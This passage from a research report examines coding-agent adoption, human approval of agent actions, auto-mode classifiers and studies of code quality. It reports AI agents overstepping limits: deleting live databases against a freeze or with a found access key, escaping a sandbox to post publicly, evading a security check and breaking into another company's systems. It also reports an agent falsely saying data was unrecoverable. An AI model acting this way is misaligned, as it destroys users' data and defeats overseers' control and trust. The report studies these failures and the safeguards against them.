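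People do not always use Codex as an agent, either. In the week before 11 June, the model used at least one external tool in 60.3% of Codex turns, for example to open a file or run a command. A turn is one user message and everything the model does in response. ChatGPT used a tool in 21.9% of its turns, for example to search the web. The researchers describe tool use as an imperfect measure of agency, since a web search may be part of an ordinary conversation.

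### What do people ask Codex to do?

Language models sorted a sample of requests into categories by the result the user wanted, and Johnston and colleagues did not read users' messages. A request to fix the shop's rounding bug would count as code implementation, even though the agent also has to search files and run tests. A question about why the shop rounds half a cent up would count as code understanding.

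The largest categories in all three groups related to software:

- Engineering operations includes managing branches and pull requests, setting up the environment a program runs in, and investigating failures in live systems.
- Code implementation covers new features, bug fixes and rewriting existing code without changing what it does.
- Code understanding means answering questions about a codebase or planning a change to it.
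- Code validation covers testing and security reviews.
- Application management includes configuring Codex itself, entering data and carrying out actions on websites.

Users mostly asked for finished work rather than advice. In earlier research on ChatGPT that the study cites, users asked for information or guidance in nearly half of all prompts. This contrast suggests that people use agents differently from chatbots. But Codex users also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users, and many are programmers with code to change.

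Outside OpenAI, engineering operations took up the largest share of Codex output at most levels of seniority. Code implementation was especially common among early-career workers and contractors, while managers and executives used Codex more for documents and similar material. But there was no simple split in which junior staff delegated coding and senior staff delegated management.

The accuracy of these categories depends on the models that assign them. A related classifier labels people as developers, other knowledge workers or personal users. When the researchers tested it on a small sample of OpenAI employees, it labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as other knowledge workers. Those are easy cases, however, and the test does not show how reliably the task classifier distinguishes, for example, a bug fix from a configuration change.

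### How large are the tasks?

Johnston and colleagues also had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI, counting active work but not waiting time. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn from people who let OpenAI train on their data.

In December 2025, 35.4% of these users sent at least one request that the model estimated at an hour or more, and by May 2026, 70.2% did. The share for requests of at least eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that 80.6% of users in May sent at least one request of more than half an hour.

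These figures describe each user's largest request in a month, so they can rise without any change in the typical request. Someone who sends more requests is more likely to include a large one. If each request has a chance q of reaching eight hours, a user who sends n requests has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

of sending at least one that large. If q stayed the same, the average user would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests in May as in December to explain the whole rise. If users merely tripled their requests, the chance that any given one reached eight hours must have risen more than fourfold. This simple model treats all users alike, but it suggests that heavier use alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

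The eight-hour threshold is harder to trust than the upward trend. The researchers tested the GPT-5 mini classifier's time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The classifier therefore separates easy problems from hard ones to a useful degree.

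But Codeforces problems are self-contained and short enough for a contest of a few hours, so the test doesn't measure whether GPT-5 mini can distinguish a six-hour change to an unfamiliar codebase from a ten-hour one. The model's estimates were also longer than the competitors' actual times. The researchers attribute this partly to the competitors' exceptional speed, which is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show whether the estimates are right for an ordinary experienced programmer.

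The study measures what people were willing to hand over, whether or not the agent succeeded. A request to "build me an accounting system" counts as many hours of human work whatever the agent produces, so the growth could reflect users' ambition as well as agents' success.

Users seem to start with the largest part of the job and then ask for adjustments. In May, the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour.

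### Parallel agents and running time

Running several agents at once is still uncommon outside OpenAI. About two thirds of external Codex users never ran two agents at the same time during the week before 11 June, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% had at least five running at some point.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) had given a higher figure. According to Help Net Security, it reported that about half of Codex users ran more than one task at the same time on a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April. Johnston and colleagues counted only tasks in separate conversations that overlapped for more than 30 seconds. A looser definition in the earlier report could explain its higher figure. The stricter definition better identifies people who deliberately divide their work among agents.

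The study also adds up how long each person's agents run in a day, including short pauses. Two agents working side by side for an hour count as two hours. On 11 June, the total for the median OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, it was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock and 88% more than in early April.

Codex ran for substantially less time outside OpenAI, and the typical user turned to it only occasionally. But daily running time at the 99th percentile grew during the period studied, by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individual users.

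More people also used skills, which are saved instructions for repeated jobs. The share of weekly Codex users who used one rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills came preinstalled, so many of these users may not have written their own. But custom skills and plugins, which often connect Codex to other software, accounted for much of the growth.

### Use inside OpenAI and Anthropic

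OpenAI's workers are a poor guide to what most programmers do. They know the models well, have no usage limits, and can ask the people who built the product for help. Their behaviour shows how people use agents when the agents are free to them and their employer encourages it.

By January 2026, engineers at OpenAI had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, but the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Codex's share of output in those teams rose to about 20% by early April and to about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and asking staff for feedback at the time, so the agent's usefulness was not the only reason for the increase.

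Output grew even faster than adoption. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output across ChatGPT and Codex grew 13-fold for the median member of OpenAI's legal staff and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. This doesn't mean that researchers did 50 times as much research. Much of the growth came from the switch to agents, which produce far more text per request, and OpenAI's staff have no reason to save tokens.

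In its S-1, Anthropic put the share of its code that Claude writes at over 90% in September 2026. The company sells Claude Code, so it had a reason to highlight this figure to investors.

The figure also doesn't measure how much of the work engineers delegate. Claude may write all the code both for an engineer who describes each small edit and for one who hands over a whole feature. Counting lines per engineer has a similar problem, because agents can easily produce long code and a shorter solution is often better.

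### Full sessions from open-source programmers

Researchers need the conversation as well as the finished code to see how people divide the work with an agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The programmers had installed Entire, a tool that records what they ask an agent, what the agent does and which lines end up in a commit. By September 2026, the collection contained more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million agent actions, an average of about 13 prompts per session and 9 actions per prompt.

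Among the prompts that a language model could place in a specific category, the most common were requests to understand existing code.

| What the user wanted | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Manage versions of the code | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Find and fix faults | 12.1% |
| Other | 31.5% |

Rewriting code, testing and setting up connections made up the rest. Both SWE-chat and the Codex study show people using agents for much more than writing code. The large "other" category needs some care to interpret, because the classifier processed each prompt without the conversation around it, and a prompt such as "yes, do that" could belong to any category.

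Baumann and colleagues then compared who wrote the committed code in each session. In 25.0% of sessions, people wrote all of it themselves and used the agent to explain code, look for bugs or manage versions. In 33.9%, both contributed. In the remaining 41.1%, the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines, which the researchers call vibe coding. (Other writers often reserve the term for people who accept code without reading it.)

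The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. This is some of the best evidence that programmers are handing over more of the coding. But the collection of sessions also changed. Its first release, in April, covered 205 projects, and 85% of the sessions came from Claude Code. By September it covered 707 projects, and Claude Code's share had fallen to 69%. People who joined later may have worked differently from the start, so we can't tell from the increase how much any one programmer changed her habits.

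Only 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote reached a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. The share was 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 55.9% when the user and the agent both contributed. The agents may have done better work in the first case, or the users may have checked it less carefully.

Handing over nearly all the writing also cost more, with a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both contributed. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, flagged 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when both contributed. The researchers adjusted the cost comparison for the type of request and project, but they could not randomly assign people to a way of working, so differences between the tasks may still explain part of the gap.

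SWE-chat includes only users who chose to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. Sessions that produced no commit often left no record, so the dataset misses some cases where a user gave up. Neither SWE-chat nor the GitHub studies cover private company code.

The sessions also give context for OpenAI's eight-hour tasks. In SWE-chat, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten finished within a minute and a half. Only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A short turn can still save a person hours, because an agent reads and writes much faster. But most of the time these programmers were exchanging frequent, short messages with the agent rather than giving it a large job to do unattended.

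Many users also kept close control of the details, even when they left nearly all the coding to the agent. The most common type, which the researchers call the expert nitpicker, has a stable goal and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. This pattern accounted for 36.7% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and users objected to the agent's work about as often in those sessions as in others.

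## How much human approval remains, and what has gone wrong without it?

The expert nitpickers in SWE-chat often corrected their agents' work, which is different from approving actions in advance. In the shop example, the programmer approved seven actions while the agent worked, and a colleague reviewed the finished change. Each check can catch mistakes the other misses.

| What a human checks | What she can catch | What she can miss |
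|---|---|---|
| Each action, before the agent carries it out | A command that would delete the shop's customer records | A wrong rounding rule built up through several reasonable edits |
| The finished change, before merging it | The wrong rounding rule | Deleted records or a leaked password, which leave no trace in the code |
| Nothing | Nothing | All of these |

A user who approves nothing in advance can still watch the agent and interrupt it.

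*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger does not seem to make people check more.

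The 61% includes anyone who approves one type of request without checking, such as reading files, even if they check all the others. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The percentages therefore may not hold for developers in general.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Usage records don't rely on people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API sample is 998,481 separate tool calls, which are single requests to take an action such as running a command or opening a file.

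Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, and they also interrupted it more.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic points out that some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people finding a setting they already wanted.

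The median turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or stopped because the user interrupted, and this hardly changed over several months. The longest turns got longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling and people were returning to work from the holidays. SWE-chat, which is independent of Anthropic, also has mostly short turns and a few very long ones.

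The long turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in users giving its models more autonomy. An agent that can finish a task alone may also do damage while working on it.

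Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the API tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This overstates its share of agent deployments, because a programming task needs many calls. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude classified 0.8% of actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in this sample.

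### Why automatic approvals and interruptions rise together

Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing its next request, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting is their main way to stop it. Interruptions can therefore rise simply because more users have turned on automatic approval.

Suppose users interrupt a share m of turns when they approve actions by hand and a share f when approval is automatic. If a is the share of turns with automatic approval, the overall rate is

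interruptions = (1 − a)m + af

If users interrupt 1% of turns when approving actions manually and 21% when approving them automatically, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic approval grows from 20% to 40%. (This treats Anthropic's shares of sessions as shares of turns.) The switch to automatic approval could therefore explain the whole increase, but only if users interrupt 21 times as often after switching. A gap that large suggests there are other causes too. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks and may have learned when to step in.

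Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users still monitor their agents. These users do pay some attention, but mostly to the quality of the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is a poor defence against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

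### Approval fatigue

People who click "approve" many times a day stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and unclear requests make it worse.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the action went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). These reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is.

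Anthropic found that users approve 97% of requests, but this does not prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, reported in August 2026, in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

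Auto mode's classifier, the model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Humans stopped only 6 of the commands it let through. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), so the human check would have added almost nothing.

These testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan with a similar result. When 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than requiring approval for each one.

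Many users had already stopped approving each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect only tiredness.

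### Software that approves actions

Anthropic responded by letting software make most of these decisions. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released auto mode as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan for sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor.

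Most actions are now approved automatically for new users, whether or not they have learned to trust the agent. Any later rise in automatic approval will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default, just as the February figures partly reflected the old one.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

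In the experiment with paid testers, the humans let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. The classifier's advantage would disappear if users in auto mode ran enough agents for long enough to generate eight times as many dangerous commands. Some users do run more agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai says he uses auto mode for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions at once. He switches back to step-by-step approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, because that work affects other people.

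Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. Several of the best-documented failures happened in these systems.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but nothing prevented it from running the command.

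The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery system and worked on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the failure, because a model generates them after the event in the same way as any other text.

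The developer Alexey Grigorev lost a live system on 26 February 2026 while using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what already exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete the duplicates.

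Grigorev copied the old file to his new computer. Claude loaded it without his noticing, then proposed deleting everything Terraform managed, which now included the DataTalks.Club course platform. The proposal looked sensible to him, so he didn't stop it. The command destroyed a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

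Grigorev checked on the agent but did not follow every step. He caught the first mistake but missed the second. He has since added deletion protection and a daily test that restores a backup. He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting agents run them.

In late April 2026, Cursor's agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. Railway, which hosted the database, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access key for the entire PocketOS account and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately.

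Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted PocketOS for 30 hours. Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of speaking to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on both routes.

Replit and Railway responded mainly by limiting what an agent could reach and making deletion easier to undo, rather than by adding more approval requests. Both measures work even when nobody is paying attention.

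A case at Amazon is harder to interpret because the company disputes the agent's role. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had a service interruption after engineers let the company's own agent, Kiro, make changes. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which interrupted a system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access rights and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

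The two accounts are compatible. An agent usually has the same permissions as the person running it, so excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to production systems.

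### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Approving actions one at a time also works poorly when an agent runs for days. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that it had paused internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. OpenAI had given a limited group access and was monitoring the model when it began to behave in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

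In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the task's instructions called for a public pull request on GitHub. The model got around the sandbox and opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another case, the model evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

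OpenAI says the failures happened because each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempt to get around the safeguards. These are OpenAI's own judgements from a small set of tasks, and the model was not available to customers.

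### Is approval disappearing, or moving to the finished work?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents rather than supervising them less. They let the agent work, step in when something goes wrong and examine the result. Adobe, a software company, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, now work this way, letting agents run in auto mode and having engineers review the finished pull requests. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people examine a few important decisions more closely than many small ones.

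People may be checking finished work less. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". One remark is weak evidence, but Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests with an AI co-author received fewer recorded comments and reviews than purely human ones, and programmers merged them faster. The difference could mean that reviewers were less careful, or that the AI-assisted changes were simpler.

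Salerno and colleagues also found that how much users check depends on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and time pressure. Checking less is reasonable when a task is unimportant, but users who check less because they are in a hurry behave as Gwern predicted, since being in a hurry doesn't make the agent safer.

The evidence fits Anthropic's reading fairly well for code, because a reviewer can still reject a bad change before it affects anyone. It fits less well for the actions an agent takes while working. Reviewing a pull request would not have revealed that PocketOS's database was about to be deleted, and Grigorev's platform was gone by the time he could examine the result. Human approval of individual actions is declining, and classifiers, sandboxes and delayed deletion are partly replacing it.

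When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of agents' actions, or a way to undo those actions.

### Did the failures slow adoption?

The failures may have slowed the growth in use, but they did not stop it. In surveys cited by Wu and colleagues, the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. In an Anthropic study of sessions up to that month, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week per user. A few days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

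Companies restricted particular uses of agents instead of giving them up. Kai's employer considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let engineers skip permission checks altogether, though it later accepted auto mode. Amazon's requirement for a second reviewer is another restriction. When outages hit Amazon's shopping website in March 2026, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. Nolan reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone removed the reference.

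None of these companies attributed its new safeguards to a law or an insurer. Anthropic opposes laws requiring a human to approve every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Its experiment supports that view, although Anthropic sells autonomous agents and has an interest in avoiding such laws. The argument does not apply to laws requiring working backups or a delay before deletion.

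The failures that most slowed an AI company happened during its own development and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the intrusion as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards, along with signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

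Gwern had acknowledged that fear of rare but very bad outcomes might slow agents down. That happened here, but the pause affected models that customers did not yet have, and OpenAI's count of weekly agent users still doubled between late July and August.

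## Is the work good, and does more software get finished?

Developers kept using agents after the failures, but neither continued use nor a merged pull request shows that the agents' work is good. In the shop example, a colleague merged a fix that passed all thirteen tests, and the customer's next invoice was still wrong. A researcher counting merged pull requests would have recorded a success. The other usual measures have similar gaps.

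| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Somebody with authority accepted the change | Faults the reviewer overlooked, and careless approval |
| Reverts (changes a project undoes after merging them) | Some mistakes were bad enough to undo | Faults nobody has found, or that somebody fixed another way |
| Later changes to the same code | People had to return to it, or wanted to | Whether they were repairing it or building on it |
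| Pull requests per developer | How many changes people produce | What the changes are worth |
| Releases (published versions) | Software reached the point of publication | Whether anybody uses it |
| Downloads and ratings | People tried the software | Software that companies and individuals build for themselves |

### How often do projects accept agents' work?

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code in 157 open-source projects with 567 that the same developers made without it. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no further changes. Maintainers therefore merged about 46 of every 100 Claude Code pull requests without further changes,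 compared with about 53 of every 100 others.

Most rejections had more to do with the project than with faulty code. For example, some maintainers preferred another solution, and some pull requests were too large. But many first versions contained faults, since bug fixes were the most common revision to the Claude Code changes.

These rates are weak evidence of how often Claude Code succeeds at the tasks it is given, because a developer could discard a useless result without opening a pull request. The researchers found pull requests by searching for a line that Claude Code adds to the description, so they missed any where the developer had deleted that line.

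They then dropped 54 pull requests that were still open and 176 from developers who had made too few human pull requests for a fair comparison. The second group probably included many of the people who relied on the agent most. In a sample of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 18.8% added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and a new test is often easier to accept than a new feature. All of the Claude Code pull requests date from February to April 2025, when the product was still a preview.

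### What happens after the merge?

In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (September 2026), Kraishan followed changes for 90 days after projects merged them. The study's 37,623 pull requests come from projects with more than 100 stars. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the models that changed many programmers' minds about agents. The merge rates below are calculated from his counts.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
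|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 52 |

Claude Code's merge rate here is 25 percentage points lower than in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, which shows how much this measure depends on the choice of projects and pull requests. It also depends on how each product works. Copilot's cloud agent works in a draft pull request, so failed attempts stay visible, whereas a Codex user can review the result and discard it before opening a pull request.

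Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human changes. The differences for the other three agents could easily be due to chance. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote a change matters more than whether an agent or a human wrote it. But users chose which tasks to give each agent, so easier tasks could explain Codex's lower rate.

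The comparison has two other weaknesses. Only 29% of the agents' pull requests come from the projects that supplied the human ones. Kraishan also detected reverts by searching for later commits that touched the same file and had a message typical of a revert, but such a commit may have undone somebody else's change.

His figures for later changes look very good for Claude Code, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for humans. Most of that gap comes from dividing by the size of the pull request. Two follow-up commits amount to 0.4 per 100 lines on a typical Claude Code pull request of 495 lines, but 3.8 on a typical human one of 52. Claude Code's follow-up commit count was only slightly below the human count before this adjustment for size.

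Kraishan searched the added code for patterns that suggest security risks, such as passwords written directly into a file. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its pull requests were by far the largest. Per line, the differences between agents and humans were negligible. A pattern search does not show whether an attacker could exploit the code, and it misses flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact.

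Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan had no review records for the human pull requests, so these waiting times don't show whether reviewers put off agents' work more than people's.

Overall, his results are evidence against an early surge of reverts and repairs in popular projects, but ninety days is too short to show whether the code becomes harder to maintain over several years.

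### Would maintainers merge what passes the tests?

Benchmarks count every attempt, including failures that developers would discard, but they usually replace the reviewer with a set of tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or a model had written them.

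METR also gave the maintainers 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is ready to merge, so METR expressed every model's score as a percentage of this human rate. A model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In the shop example, the agent might write a new rounding function in the pricing file although the project already has one. All thirteen tests would pass, but a maintainer would ask for a single function so that nobody has to correct the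 same rule twice.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different but equally good solution. To see how often this happened, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a valid solution for only one of the problems.

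METR gave each model a single attempt, while a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The difference also helps explain why projects accepted so many of the Claude Code pull requests. A developer had chosen to submit those and could improve them after review, while nobody selected or improved the agents' work in METR's test.

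### METR's trials of developers' speed

Good changes may still take longer to produce with an agent than without one. In early 2025, METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on codebases they knew well. The developers estimated how long each task would take, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Random assignment matters because developers might otherwise use AI mainly for easy tasks or only for hard ones.

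The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, as Bowley notes in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026). Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

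The slowdown finding is now dated. It describes early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code unusually well. METR tried to update it with a follow-up, published in February 2026, that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers in the follow-up | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
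| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include a slowdown and a large speedup. Bowley warns against presenting the first row as proof of an 18% gain, because METR itself considers the data unreliable.

The experiment ran into trouble because agents had become popular. Developers increasingly refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit, but they hold back one task in ten, and on those it would save 50%. The true average saving is then

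0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%

which is more than twice the measured one.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, according to a statement reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents, answers email and returns an hour later, it is unclear how much of that hour to count toward each task.

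METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The developers' reluctance to give up AI is evidence that they value it, though the first trial showed that people can enjoy a tool that slows them down.

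### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on a whole organisation comes from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, sells customer-support software and pays for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The paper therefore treats the company's results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

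The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this rise may not be due to AI, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change in her coworkers' output over the same months. By this stricter method, the increase was about 1.5-fold. Two other standard methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

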